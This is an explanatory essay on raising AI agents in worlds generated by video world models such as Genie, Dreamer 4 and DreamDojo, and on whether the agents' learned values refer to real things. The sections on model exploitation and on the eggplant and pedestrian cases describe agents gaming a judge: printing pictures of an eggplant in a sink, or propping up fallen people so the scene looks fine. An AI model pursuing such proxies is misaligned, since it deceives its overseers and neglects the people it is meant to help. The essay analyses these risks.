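# Raising AI agents in worlds generated from real video: what their values refer to

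## What does it mean to raise an agent in a world generated from video?

An artificial agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and registers what happens. Researchers who want an agent to learn by practice have usually put it in the physical world or in a hand-built simulator, such as a game or physics engine, whose objects and physics people programmed. A newer option is a video world model, a neural network that predicts the next frames of video from past frames and an agent's actions. The agent receives each new frame and chooses an action, which the model uses to predict what comes next. This loop produces a generated world, an interactive street or kitchen that nobody programmed or filmed in exactly that form.

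Many of these models learned from footage of real streets, kitchens and robots, so one might hope that the goals an agent learns in the worlds they generate concern real things. Whether they do depends partly on engineering and partly on the old philosophical problem of how anything in a mind comes to be about something outside it.

### Policies, rewards and rollouts

An agent's policy chooses actions based on what the agent observes. For a robot arm, an observation may be a camera image together with an instruction such as "close the drawer", and an action may be a small movement of the gripper. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. Each attempt produces a rollout, a sequence of actions and resulting frames. Some procedure then gives the rollout a numerical score, called the reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make the actions in high-scoring rollouts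 more likely, and the agent tries again. For this to work, the policy has to produce the kind of behaviour that scored well, but it doesn't need to represent reward, so training leaves open what the agent is pursuing, if anything.

Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, gives the usual notation. The environment has a state s, meaning how things actually stand, and the agent receives only an observation o of it, such as an image. Given o and a task g, the policy π picks an action. A transition function T turns the old state and the action into a new state, and a reward function R scores the state against the task. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward when the attempt ends at step H:

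ρ(π) = E[R(s_H, g)]

In a real kitchen, T is the physics of the kitchen, and every use of it takes up a robot's time. A world model in Yang's broad sense replaces the real thing with three parts that researchers estimate from data: T̂ predicts the next observation, R̂ scores the attempt, and Ĝ supplies starting scenes and tasks. For robots, T̂ is commonly a video world model. R̂ is often a judge model, a vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together) that watches a rollout and scores whether the robot did the task. Training now pushes up a different quantity:

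ρ̂(π) = E[R̂([o_0, …, o_H], g)]

R takes a state as input, while R̂ takes pictures. Once the starting scene is in place, the calculation uses only frames and no state of the kitchen. This is not a mistake on Yang's part, since a judge model watching a real kitchen through a camera also works from pictures, and so, in a sense, does a human supervisor. But in the generated kitchen the network causes the pictures, whereas in the real one an actual vegetable does.

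### Generated worlds, hand-built simulators and recordings

A hand-built simulator stores the position, mass and shape of each object, computes how the objects move, and then draws the picture. A developer can therefore check whether a cube is on the table by looking up its coordinates, and give the reward accordingly. But the rendered images differ from camera images, and the programmed physics differs from real physics, so, as Yang notes, policies trained in such simulators often perform poorly on real hardware.

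In a world generated from video, a network produces each new frame based on patterns in the footage it was trained on. No one specifies the mass of a cup; the network generates frames in which the cup-shaped region moves much as cups moved in the footage. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 needs no explicit 3D data in advance and responds only to the agent's actions, with no information about the agent's goals, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* (2025). The reward therefore has to come from outside the model. Whether a network that predicts frames this well also forms something like an internal list of objects is an empirical question that looking at the frames can't answer.

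An agent can watch a thousand hours of recordings of people loading dishwashers and never find out what would have happened if a hand had gone left instead of right. Yang describes two ways to learn from such fixed data. Imitation copies expert demonstrations and tends to be fragile in situations they did not cover. Offline reinforcement learning works out a policy from logged attempts and has to be pessimistic about anything the log leaves uncertain. In a generated world, the agent can move the hand left and see a result, but that result is a prediction, and the network has to extrapolate more as the agent strays further from what people filmed.

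This can lead to model exploitation, in which a policy uses errors in the world model or the judge to earn reward that it would not earn in reality. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* (2026) warns that an agent that learns from inaccurate physics may become very good at solving problems that do not exist outside the simulation.

Yang's reason for accepting the risk is that practice in the real world can be slow or harmful. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman players of Go, where each trial takes almost no time or resources, but a robot must make each attempt in real time. In some digital settings trials are easy to run but can do damage, since an agent that practises on a live user account can move real money. Yang therefore proposes that agents do most of their practice inside a world model and go into the real world sparingly, for validation and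 fresh data, which should improve both the world model and the agent.

### From training a skill to raising an agent

Most of this work concerns skills. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), for example, a robot policy practises by reinforcement learning in a learned world model called WorldGym. Its tasks include closing a drawer, taking sushi off a plate and stacking a green cube on a yellow one. Each instruction gives the robot a goal from outside, and nobody expects the robot to keep that goal after the episode ends, which would be undesirable in a kitchen robot.

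Raising an agent involves more than training its skills. Parents teach a child to tie its shoes, but they also hope the child will turn out a certain way and stay that way when they are not in the room. To raise an agent in a generated world is to let its learned values form there. Learned values are the things an agent has come, through training, to pursue for their own sake. (They are unrelated to the "value function" of reinforcement learning, which estimates future reward.) Skill training and raising are not sharply separate, since a long enough course of skill training may leave lasting dispositions whether or not anyone intended them. But raising an agent succeeds only if its values hold up when nobody is giving instructions, whereas a skill has to work when someone calls on it.

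Much of the thinking about raising AI concerns brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that learns continually under the guidance of built-in reward circuits, as the brain does in Steven Byrnes's account. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher. He divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex and by his estimate makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, starts life with no useful content and builds up concepts and skills from experience. The steering part, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, is specified by the genes, and one of its functions is to send reward to the learning part. In his deliberately oversimplified example, a squirrel's steering part rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards high social status, so two similar learning systems produce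 very different animals. The steering part has no direct access to what the learning part has learned. It can react to food in the mouth but can't recognize debt or popularity, so a goal like getting out of debt has to arise from a long interaction between built-in rewards and learned concepts. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write the steering part.

Upbringing alone is therefore not enough. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* (Byrnes, revised 2026) proposes, as a rough formula, that appropriate innate social instincts plus appropriate life experience give an AGI pro-social goals and values. Byrnes argues that raising an AGI in a loving family would not suffice, because people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees and some of them lost limbs. A generated world, however faithful, could supply only the life experience.

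One reason to make that experience artificial, at least at the start, is speed. Byrnes considers a brain-like AGI that runs 1,000 times faster than a person, so that it lives through about twenty years in a week of computing. If its upbringing also required thousands of hours of live conversation with humans, those conversations would take up most of the training time, and teams that skipped them would get ahead. He speculates that such an agent might learn mostly by watching ordinary videos of people, which developers can speed up. A generated world would also let the agent act and see what happens, but it would not automatically run faster than real time. The Decoder reports that Genie 3 runs at 24 frames per second, roughly the frame rate of a film.

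The other reason is safety. In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Jake Cannell (2022) wants to raise brain-like agents in simulation and test their altruism there before anyone releases them. He remarks in passing that an agent raised in a cartoon world could see only a cartoon reality. Generating the world from real footage seems like the obvious way to avoid this.

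### An eggplant and a pedestrian

Two cases show how much the remedy would have to do.

In the eggplant case, developers reward an agent for putting an eggplant into a sink. *World-Gymnast* includes the instruction "put the eggplant in the blue sink" among its tasks. Suppose that the agent practices in a generated kitchen, that a judge model awards the points, and that the agent is of the right kind and trains long enough to develop a lasting goal.

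The agent's goal might be about real eggplants in real sinks. It might instead be about generated eggplants, if those count as things, which persist from frame to frame in the generated kitchen and move when the gripper pushes them. Someone who hoards gold in a video game similarly wants gold in the game, not metal or yellow pixels. Or the agent might care about producing frames that a judge model would score as an eggplant in a sink.

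Inside the generated kitchen, these goals call for the same movements and earn the same points, so training can't favour one over another. In a real kitchen with a camera, a crate of vegetables and a colour printer, they lead to different behaviour. An agent that cares about real eggplants goes to the crate, even when the camera is off. One that cares about pictures may find the printer more convenient, and one that cares about generated eggplants may find nothing worth doing there.

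In the pedestrian case, developers reward an agent for helping someone who has fallen in a generated street. This case is invented, but it draws on existing technology. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind's Genie 4 simulates people whose movements and conversation a user can steer as the scene runs. The company lists training environments for robots and agents among the model's purposes. Again, the agent might come to care about real people, about generated people, or about scenes in which someone appears to be all right.

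The pedestrian is a much harder case than the eggplant. A clear picture from a good angle is usually enough to show whether an eggplant is in a sink, but not whether someone has been helped. A person back on their feet may be concussed, or may have wanted above all to be left sitting until the dizziness passed. The frames of a generated street show a face and a posture, but there is no brain behind them that could be concussed. A judge model that scores those frames can reward an upright, smiling figure, and an agent could satisfy it perfectly by learning to prop people up. The stakes also differ, because a robot can move eggplants without caring about them, while an agent acting freely in a city needs to care about the people there.

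### Transfer, reference and value

It is easy to run together several things that one might want to know about these agents.

Transfer is how well behaviour learned in a generated world or simulator works in reality. Researchers measure it by putting the robot in front of a real sink and counting how often it succeeds. Reference concerns which thing or kind of thing in the world the agent's concept, such as its concept of eggplants, is about. That thing is the concept's referent. Value concerns what the agent pursues for its own sake, and whether that goal is about the referent or about something that only accompanied it in training.

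Good transfer does not establish what an agent's concepts refer to. A policy that treats anything purple and oblong as an eggplant will do well in every kitchen where eggplants are the only purple, oblong things, but it will mistake a rolled-up purple sock for one. An agent can also have a concept without the matching skill. A person who has only read about eggplants can think about them and still handle them clumsily.

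An agent can also have concepts that refer to real pedestrians without valuing those pedestrians. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can answer questions about honour and justice correctly but are not motivated by the answers. An agent might likewise have an accurate concept of real pedestrians, predict what they will do and know when they are hurt, while caring only about how the scene looks. Valuing real pedestrians does seem to require reference, since it is hard to see how an agent could value them if nothing in it referred to them. But an agent that valued them might still be clumsy on a wet pavement, just as a well-meaning bystander might not know first aid.

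So a claim about one of these matters is not evidence for the others without further argument. In the Genie 4 announcement, which TechRadar quotes, Google says that practice in truer-to-life environments brings agents "closer to their successful deployment in the physical world". This is a claim about transfer, and even if it is entirely right, a robot that helps people up from real pavements every day could still be doing so to produce a certain picture rather than for the people's sake.

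## How does recorded footage become a world that responds to actions?

Dreamer 4, a system from Google DeepMind, turns recorded footage into a responsive world and trains an agent inside it. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the method in full. The main data are 2,541 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, a game of mining and building in a world made of blocks. Dreamer 4's best-known result is also from Minecraft, but developers apply much the same steps to footage of real streets and kitchens.

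### Compressing the frames

One colour frame of the Minecraft footage, at 640 by 360 pixels, contains almost 700,000 numbers. Most are redundant, since neighbouring pixels are often nearly the same colour, as in a patch of blue sky. The first network, the tokenizer, has an encoder that compresses each frame into a shorter list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder that turns the code back into a picture. In Dreamer 4, the code for one frame has 8,192 numbers, about one for every 84 in the original.

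Hafner and colleagues train the encoder and decoder together to reproduce each frame. They measure the error pixel by pixel and with a second score meant to track how similar two images look. During training they blank out a random share of each image, up to 90%, so the encoder has to work out the hidden parts from the visible ones. They found that this made the generated video more spatially consistent.

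### Predicting the next code

The second network, the dynamics model, learns a probability distribution:

p(z_{t+1} | z_1, …, z_t, a_1, …, a_t)

Here z_t is the code of frame t, and a_t is the action at that frame, which in Minecraft is the state of the mouse and keyboard. The distribution gives the probability of each possible next frame, given the frames and actions so far. It serves as T̂, the learned transition function defined above.

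The network needs to predict a distribution over next frames because the past rarely determines exactly what happens next. For example, a zombie may turn left or right. If the network had to predict a single frame and was trained to minimize squared error, its best prediction would be the average of the two outcomes, a blurred image of both. The usual solution is to train the network to turn random noise into a frame, so that different noise produces different frames.

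Dreamer 4 builds on a method of this kind called flow matching. Take a clean code x_1 from the footage and a list of random numbers x_0 of the same length, and mix them:

x_τ = (1 − τ) x_0 + τ x_1

The signal level τ is a random number between 0, which gives pure noise, and 1, which gives the clean code. (The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the two ends of this scale and have nothing to do with the order of frames.) The network f, with adjustable weights θ, receives the mixture, the signal level and the context c, which consists of the earlier codes and the actions. Training adjusts θ to make this loss small:

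L(θ) = E ‖ f_θ(x_τ, τ, c) − (x_1 − x_0) ‖²

The difference x_1 − x_0 is the direction from the noise to the clean code. The squared double bars add up the squared errors over all the numbers in the code, and E averages over clips, noise and signal levels. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) use the same loss with the direction reversed for a robot world model at Nvidia.

To generate a frame, the program starts from fresh noise and takes K steps of size d = 1/K in the direction that the network predicts:

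x_{τ+d} = x_τ + d · f_θ(x_τ, τ, c)

At the first step the input is all noise, so the network can only point towards the average of everything that might come next. As the picture becomes clearer, the later steps settle on one possibility.

The loss compares lists of numbers that encode pictures, with no separate term for objects such as a zombie, a cup or a pedestrian. It weights all the numbers equally, so large areas of background dominate. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had this problem with street video (*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, 2026). With the plain loss, their model produced good-looking routine traffic but was poor at modeling how other road users behave when it matters for safety. They added extra weight to the parts of the encoding where those road users appear.

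### Running the loop

A rollout in Dreamer 4 begins with a stretch of recorded play. The policy picks an action, the dynamics model turns noise into the code of the next frame, and the program adds that code to the context for generating the following frame. The policy works from the network's internal representations, so the agent can practise without the frames being decoded into images. Hafner and colleagues decode the rollouts so that people can view them.

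The loop has to be fast. Minecraft runs at 20 frames per second, but the starting model, taking 64 steps per frame, produced only 0.8 on one graphics processor. Cutting the steps to four raised the speed to 9.1 but made the video much worse. Its score on a standard measure of how far generated video departs from recordings, where lower is better, rose from 306 to 875. A method called shortcut forcing recovers most of the lost quality. It gives the network the step size as a further input and trains each large step to land where two steps of half the size would have landed. This brought the score down to 329 with four steps. After many further changes, the finished model reached 57 at 21 frames per second.

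A second difficulty is that each generated frame becomes input to the next, so small errors, such as a slightly wrong edge, can accumulate until the scene is no longer coherent. Shortcut forcing helps with this too. During training, each frame in a sequence gets its own level of noise, so the network learns to work from imperfect past frames. When the model runs, the program corrupts the past frames slightly, so that the next prediction depends less on fine details that may be wrong. The network also predicts the clean code instead of the direction towards it, which Hafner and colleagues suspect leaves less room for fine-grained errors to accumulate.

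The context holds 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. If the agent turns away from a house for longer than that, the model has to generate the house again without any frame that shows it. Once a rollout has run for ten seconds, the context contains no recorded frames, and the footage affects what happens only through the weights it shaped during training.

### Training the agent, and the diamond

Hafner and colleagues train the system in three phases. First, the tokenizer and the dynamics model learn from video and actions, as described above. Next, the researchers add outputs for a policy and for predicted reward. For each of 20 tasks, such as mining iron ore, they train the policy to imitate the human players and the reward output to match the game's log of events. In the last phase, called imagination training, they train the policy by reinforcement learning on rollouts that the world model generates,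 using the predicted reward as the score. A penalty keeps the policy from straying too far from human play. The world model stays fixed during this phase, and the agent doesn't play the actual game until it is tested.

The test was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced human player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent played 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new world and starting with nothing. It made a stone pickaxe in 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent that learned only from recordings had found a diamond.

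About seven games in a thousand is a low rate, but the same system never found a diamond before its last phase of training. Before that phase, it had only copied human players, and it made an iron pickaxe in 17% of games. So practice in the generated world taught the agent something that imitation had not. The agent did not have to plan the whole route, though, because during the test it received a fixed list of subtasks in order, from mining logs to mining diamonds.

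The "reality" in this experiment is a game, a hand-built simulator with exact rules, and a learned copy of it may be much easier to get right than a learned copy of a kitchen. Hafner and colleagues also trained the world model on 180 hours of robot recordings and on 100 hours of first-person video from 45 real kitchens. They report generated videos for these, but no trained agent. Human operators steered the generated robot arm and got it to pick up objects and flip over a bowl.

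### Footage without recorded controls

The Minecraft players' keystrokes were recorded, but most video has no record of the actions behind it. A clip of somebody slicing carrots, for example, has no data on what their muscles did.

One approach is to record the actions for only a small part of the footage. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of their model on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the actions for only some of them, with a placeholder elsewhere. They scored each version's predictions of held-out play on a scale from 0%, for a model trained with no actions, to 100%, for a model trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, the model reached 53% on a pixel-by-pixel measure and 75% on a measure of image structure. With 100 hours, it reached 85% and 100%. In another test, they supplied actions only for the game's ordinary landscapes. The model reached 76% and 80% on the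 same two measures in two strange regions, one full of lava, for which its training video had no actions.

It seems that most of the video teaches the model what can happen, and a few labels are enough to link key presses to those events. But these predictions ran for only 16 frames, less than a second of play. The unlabelled clips also showed the same kind of player with the same controls, whereas a cook's hand and a robot's gripper have much less in common. *Learning Predictive Models From Observation and Interaction* (2019) provides some evidence from real streets. Its model learned from Boston driving video with recorded actions and Singapore video without them, and it predicted Singapore driving better than earlier models that could not use the unlabelled video.

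The other approach starts without recorded actions and infers a latent action, a code for what changed between one frame and the next. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) used it in *Genie* to train the first of Google DeepMind's Genie models on 30,000 hours of internet video of two-dimensional platform games. An encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and chooses one of eight codes to represent the change. A decoder then reconstructs the next frame using only the earlier frames and that code. Because the decoder already has the earlier frames, training pushes the code to carry the most important change, which in a platform game is usually the character jumping or moving left.

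When the model is running, the encoder has no next frame to look at, so Bruce and colleagues discard it and let the user choose the code. Nobody knows in advance what each code does, and Bruce and colleagues compare finding out to learning the buttons on a new controller. Each code has a consistent effect from scene to scene. They also trained a separate model on robot videos, ignoring the recorded actions, and some of its codes corresponded to down, up and left. Finally, they used the codes to teach an agent a game from video of expert play. The agent needed only 200 examples with real controls to learn to translate codes into button presses, and then did as well as an agent that had the real controls throughout.

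*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes a latent action as an abstract factor that influences how the scene develops, but this is not the same as an action. The method does not separate what the agent did from what happened around it. If a bus drives past the camera, its movement may well be the most important change between two frames.

First-person video reduces this problem because the person wearing the camera causes much of what changes in it. Gao and colleagues trained DreamDojo on such video of people doing everyday tasks. Its latent action is a list of 32 numbers, which allows finer movements than eight buttons do. The researchers then replaced the part of the network that takes in actions and continued training on a particular robot's recorded commands, so that the model learned what that robot's motors do.

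They tested whether the codes had helped by having the model predict a humanoid robot's handling of unfamiliar objects. On the benchmark built around a public set of hand-tracking videos, a model trained without the human video scored 19.95 decibels on the pixel measure (higher is better), and one trained on the video without any action codes scored 19.92. The score was 20.34 with latent actions and 20.47 with hand positions from a headset. Latent actions gave about three quarters of the benefit of measuring the hands, although all four scores fell within about half a decibel.

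### What followed, and what would follow

Even perfect action labels on every clip would leave a gap between what the footage shows and what the agent needs to know. The distribution p(z_{t+1} | …) describes what followed when the people in the footage acted in a certain way, partly for reasons that were off camera. The agent needs to know what will follow when it acts for other reasons.

Statisticians write the first quantity as p(y | a), the probability of outcome y given that someone did a. They write the second as p(y | do(a)), where "do" means that the action is set from outside, whatever would normally have prompted it. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, explain when the two come apart. Anything that the actor used in deciding, and that the model doesn't receive, can be a confounder, a hidden common cause of the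 action and the outcome. If u stands for the hidden circumstance,

p(y | a) = Σ_u p(u | a) p(y | a, u)

p(y | do(a)) = Σ_u p(u) p(y | a, u)

Both formulas sum over the circumstances, but the first weights each one by how common it is when people take action a, and the second by how common it is overall.

Here is a driving example with invented numbers. Cars with dashboard cameras pass down a street of parked cars 10,000 times. On 100 of these passes, a child is about to run out. The driver can see the child's head through the rear window of a parked car, but the camera sits lower and records only the parked cars. On 95 of the 100 passes, the driver notices the child and brakes in time. On the other five, the driver doesn't notice, drives on and hits the child. On the remaining 9,900 passes, there is no child and nobody brakes.

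| Action | What the footage shows | What happens if the agent does it on every pass |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 5 collisions in 9,905 passes (0.05%) | 100 collisions in 10,000 passes (1%) |
| Brake | A child runs out in 95 of 95 passes (100%) | A child runs out in 100 of 10,000 passes (1%) |

A world model that fitted this footage perfectly would generate a street about twenty times too safe for an agent that doesn't brake. It would also make a child appear every time the agent braked. If the agent's reward depended on keeping children out of the road, the agent could learn never to brake. More footage from the same cars wouldn't help, because the model already matches the frequencies in the footage.

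*Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this kind of error, in which the agent's own action is treated as evidence about the situation, a delusion. A human driver's braking is good evidence of a hazard, but an agent's braking is no evidence of one if the agent brakes to see what braking does. The same hidden hazard can mislead a policy that copies drivers. In an example from *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), the policy receives pictures of the road and the dashboard, and learns to brake whenever the brake indicator is already lit.

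Rezende and colleagues use a toy problem to show how a model learned from past agents' behavior can mislead a planner. In a forest, an agent meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1 point and hugging the grizzly loses 0.5, so hugging without knowing which it is earns 0.25 on average. But past agents mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies, so a model that has only their actions and rewards predicts nearly 1 point for going to the forest and hugging. A planner that relies on this model goes to the forest, even though staying home would earn 0.6.

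Confounding affects video world models less than it affects the toy model, which leaves out the bear. If the child is visible in the frames, the model can take the child into account, and that source of confounding disappears. Anything the driver heard, saw in a mirror, intended, or remembered from before the context began can still cause confounding.

Something like this may explain an error that Hafner and colleagues saw in Oasis, another Minecraft world model. When a person placed a few blocks, Oasis soon generated large structures that nobody had built. They attributed this to Oasis not having learned the game's mechanics well. But a few placed blocks are also good evidence that the player in a recording is building something, and the rest of the recording would usually show it being built.

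The Wisconsin researchers found a related failure on real roads. They took 100 dashcam recordings that end in a crash and started two driving world models, Vista and GEM, half a second before the impact, giving them the path the car had really taken. Vista generated the crash in 9 cases and GEM in 12. Most often the generated car departed from that path, for example by slowing down, as a careful driver would have done. Vista and GEM had learned from driving that almost always ended safely, so they had few examples of what happens when nobody brakes. Hidden reasons are probably not the main cause, since the danger was often in plain view. But both problems come from the drivers' foresight, which also keeps crashes out of the recordings.

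### Narrowing the gap

Labelled data can close this gap if the recorded actions did not depend on anything hidden. The cleanest way to ensure this is to choose actions at random, as medical trials do with treatments. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) did this in a hand-built driving simulator, where a program picked steering angles and speeds at random and the car could run off the road without hurting anyone. The training data combined 88,000 simulator clips, some of them from a competent driving program, with about 4 million clips of real driving. On real streets that were not in the training data, the generated car then kept closer to the commanded path, with its average deviation falling from 1.18 to 0.86, compared with 1.89 for Vista. The drawback is that the model learns about reckless driving largely from the simulator's programmed physics.

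Random actions are also wasteful, because a robot arm that moves at random will rarely pick up a cup, let alone pour from it. It is more practical to record the robot while it follows its own policy. If that policy chooses actions based on the same camera images that the world model receives, there is no hidden reason behind the actions, even though they are not random. This follows from Rezende and colleagues' definition of a confounder, and it is an advantage over demonstrations in which the person steering the robot can see more than its camera does. The robot recordings that Hafner and colleagues used contain both policy runs and human demonstrations, with failures as well as successes.

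Footage of failures matters because expert demonstrations contain so little of it. Robot world models barely respond to unusual actions, such as reaching for an object and missing it, and Gao and colleagues attribute this to training data dominated by expert demonstrations. Their own model still shows robots succeeding more often than they do in reality, and they suggest adding recordings of robots controlled by policies.

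Accident videos also provide examples of failures. The Wisconsin researchers trained a model on roughly equal parts accident footage and routine driving, and it generated the crash in 86 of the 100 cases. It generated a false crash on 8% of safe clips from the same collection, so it had not simply learned to produce a crash for any video of this kind. Such footage supplies missing outcomes, but it still records what people did for their own reasons.

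The network's design can also help. In Dreamer 4, the part that predicts frames has no access to the agent's current task. If it did, it could learn that players looking for diamonds tend to find them, and generate a diamond because the agent's task was to find one. Once the agent's training begins, Hafner and colleagues also stop training that part on the clips they select for success, so that it doesn't generate over-optimistic futures.

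How freely an agent can explore depends on what it is handling. Developers can let a robot drop a hundred eggplants beside a sink and get good data on dropped eggplants, but they can't let it try random actions on people who have fallen in the street. Footage of those people will mostly show what bystanders and paramedics chose to do. Some of them had asked where it hurt before the camera was running, so the footage leaves out answers that may have guided their choices.

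## Which generated worlds exist, and what real footage went into them?

As Google DeepMind's Genie worlds have become more realistic, the company has disclosed less about the footage behind them. The first Genie was trained only on footage of video games, which its developers describe in detail. Genie 4 generates photorealistic streets with people who talk, but Google DeepMind did not describe its training data in the announcement. Other developers disclose more, and their accounts suggest that "trained on real video" usually means trained on a mixture of real video and other data.

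### From platform games to Genie 4

Bruce and colleagues trained the first Genie on 30,000 hours of platform-game footage, which they selected from more than 200,000 hours of gaming videos on the public internet. Like Dreamer 4's main model, it was trained only on games. A user can still give it a photograph as the first frame and make a figure in the photograph move, though Bruce and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as game-like.

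Their separate robot model also learned from a mixture of about 130,000 robot demonstrations, 209,000 recordings of real robots from earlier work, and a set of simulated data.

Genie 2 followed in December 2024 with three-dimensional worlds. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's training data only as "a large-scale video dataset". Characters in the examples burst balloons and shoot barrels of explosives, which suggests that much of the footage came from games, though that is a guess. Most of the examples start from a picture made by an image generator, so even the opening view is synthetic.

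*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) doesn't describe the model's training data. The nearest thing to a description comes from Waymo, a self-driving company owned by Alphabet, which also owns Google DeepMind. Waymo (2026) mentions "an extremely large and diverse set of videos", which could include phone clips, feature films, cartoons and game recordings in any proportion. Genie 3 generates animated characters as well as Icelandic canyons, so its training data probably includes some animation.

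Since May 2026, Genie users have also been able to choose a place in the United States and start a world from Google's street-level photographs of it (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026, *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*). For example, a user can start at the Golden Gate Bridge and then put it under the sea. Rivas and colleagues present the photographs as a starting point for a world, not as training data. Google's Street View archive holds 280 billion images, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind plugs Street View into its world model*.

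Genie 4, which Google DeepMind announced on 27 October 2026, combines several models. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, Gemini Omni anchors the simulation in real-world appearance and behaviour, while other Gemini models help keep it coherent. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* describes Omni as a model that generates video from any combination of text, images, audio and video. SMARTmania's *Genie 4* reports that another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, breaks a goal into steps, checks the generated frames to see whether each step has succeeded, and changes the plan when a user intervenes. If a shopkeeper in a generated street hands over the right change, that may be because shopkeepers did so in the footage or because Gemini planned it.

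The Indian Express reports that Genie 4 learned from data that closely reflects the physical aspects of the world, a description that would fit data from a physics engine as well as film. The newspaper also mentions a competitor, Runway's GWM Worlds 2, which came out some months earlier and, like Genie 4, responds to user input and generates sound.

### A simulated robot plays draughts

Google DeepMind has also tried Genie 4 on robotics. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new frontier model, writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the video. SMARTmania describes an example in which the two models simulate Apollo, a humanoid robot from Apptronik, playing draughts. The purpose is to simulate robot scenarios before trying them in the real world, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With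 Built-In Audio*.

This is a long way from a physical Apollo playing draughts. A caption like "pick up the black piece" specifies an outcome, but a physical robot needs commands for its joints many times a second and has to adjust its grip if the piece slips. Genie 4 can generate a hand closing on a piece without anyone having found the motor commands to close it. Google DeepMind reports no success rate and no trial on hardware, and says it shortened the sequences it shows.

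The video from the Apollo demonstration also can't show whether Argon's plan would work, because the captions put that plan straight into the model that generates the frames. If the piece lands on the right square, that may be because a caption specified it. Dreamer 4's frame predictor, by contrast, never receives the agent's task.

### Driving footage and first-person video

Waymo has built a driving model on top of Genie 3 so that its software can practise rare situations, as Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reported in February. According to Waymo, most driving companies train their simulators from scratch on their own road recordings. Such simulators can draw only on what the companies' cars have encountered. One example is GAIA-1, the first driving world model from the British company Wayve, which learned from footage that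 Wayve's cars recorded in London.

Waymo's cars have driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously, but the company also wanted situations they had never encountered. It trained Genie 3 further so that it also generates lidar, the laser measurements of distance that the cars rely on. The resulting model can generate a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and an elephant in the road. The elephant's appearance presumably comes from Genie 3's training videos, which are two-dimensional and have no lidar. The model has to infer the elephant's lidar measurements largely from what it learned about other objects, such as trucks and pedestrians.

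Waymo also uses the model to replay a recorded drive along a different route. Methods that only reconstruct a scene from recordings produce visible errors if the new route strays too far, because no camera saw what is now in view. Waymo's model generates plausible imagery for those missing parts. The result looks better, but an engineer can no longer see which parts are invented.

Much more is public about DreamDojo, the robot model described above. Gao and colleagues used 44,711 hours of first-person human video, of which 43,827 came from crowdsourced recordings of everyday activities. Another 829 hours came from EgoDex, a public dataset, and 55 from tabletop tasks in their own laboratory. During training, they sampled the three sources in a ratio of 10 to 2 to 1, so the laboratory video supplied about 8% of the training samples, although it made up about 0.1% of the hours.

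They claim about 2,000 times as many scenes as the most diverse public robot datasets, but they seem to count each of the 1.1 million crowdsourced clips as a separate scene. They also report at least 9,869 unique scenes, which is still about 17 times as many as the 564 in the robot dataset with the most.

Gao and colleagues built DreamDojo from Cosmos-Predict2.5, a general video model that Nvidia had already trained. They trained it further on the human video, then on recordings of the robots they wanted to simulate. Cosmos's original training may still affect the kitchens that DreamDojo generates.

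The same applies to Nvidia's newer Cosmos 3. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) trained versions of it on first-person video of people handling things. The larger versions had started from Qwen3-VL, a model for images and text, so the 30,000 hours of video were only the last part of these models' training.

| System | Training data | How long a scene lasts | Possible actions | Limits the developers admit |
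|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | 30,000 hours of game video | Trained on 1.6-second sequences | Eight inferred action codes | A new user can't tell what each code does |
| Genie 2 | Video of undisclosed origin | Up to a minute, mostly 10–20 seconds | Keyboard and mouse | The real-time version loses quality |
| Genie 3 | Undisclosed | A few minutes, with about one minute of visual memory | Movement; text prompts that change the world | Few actions for agents; inaccurate real places; weak interaction between agents |
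| Genie 4 | Undisclosed | A few minutes of interaction | Movement and camera control; text prompts for events | Objects drift; inaccurate real places; weak interaction between agents |
| Waymo World Model | Genie 3's undisclosed video, then further training for Waymo's sensors | No figure given | Driving inputs, road layouts, text | Long scenes are harder to keep stable |
| DreamDojo | Cosmos-Predict2.5's earlier data, 44,711 hours of real human video, then robot recordings | Over a minute, with the last 12 frames as context | Continuous robot commands | Robots succeed too often |
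| Cosmos 3, as Dong and colleagues trained it | Nvidia's earlier data, then 30,000 hours of real human video | Tested over 1.6 seconds | Movements of the camera, arms and hands | Objects are much less accurate than hands |

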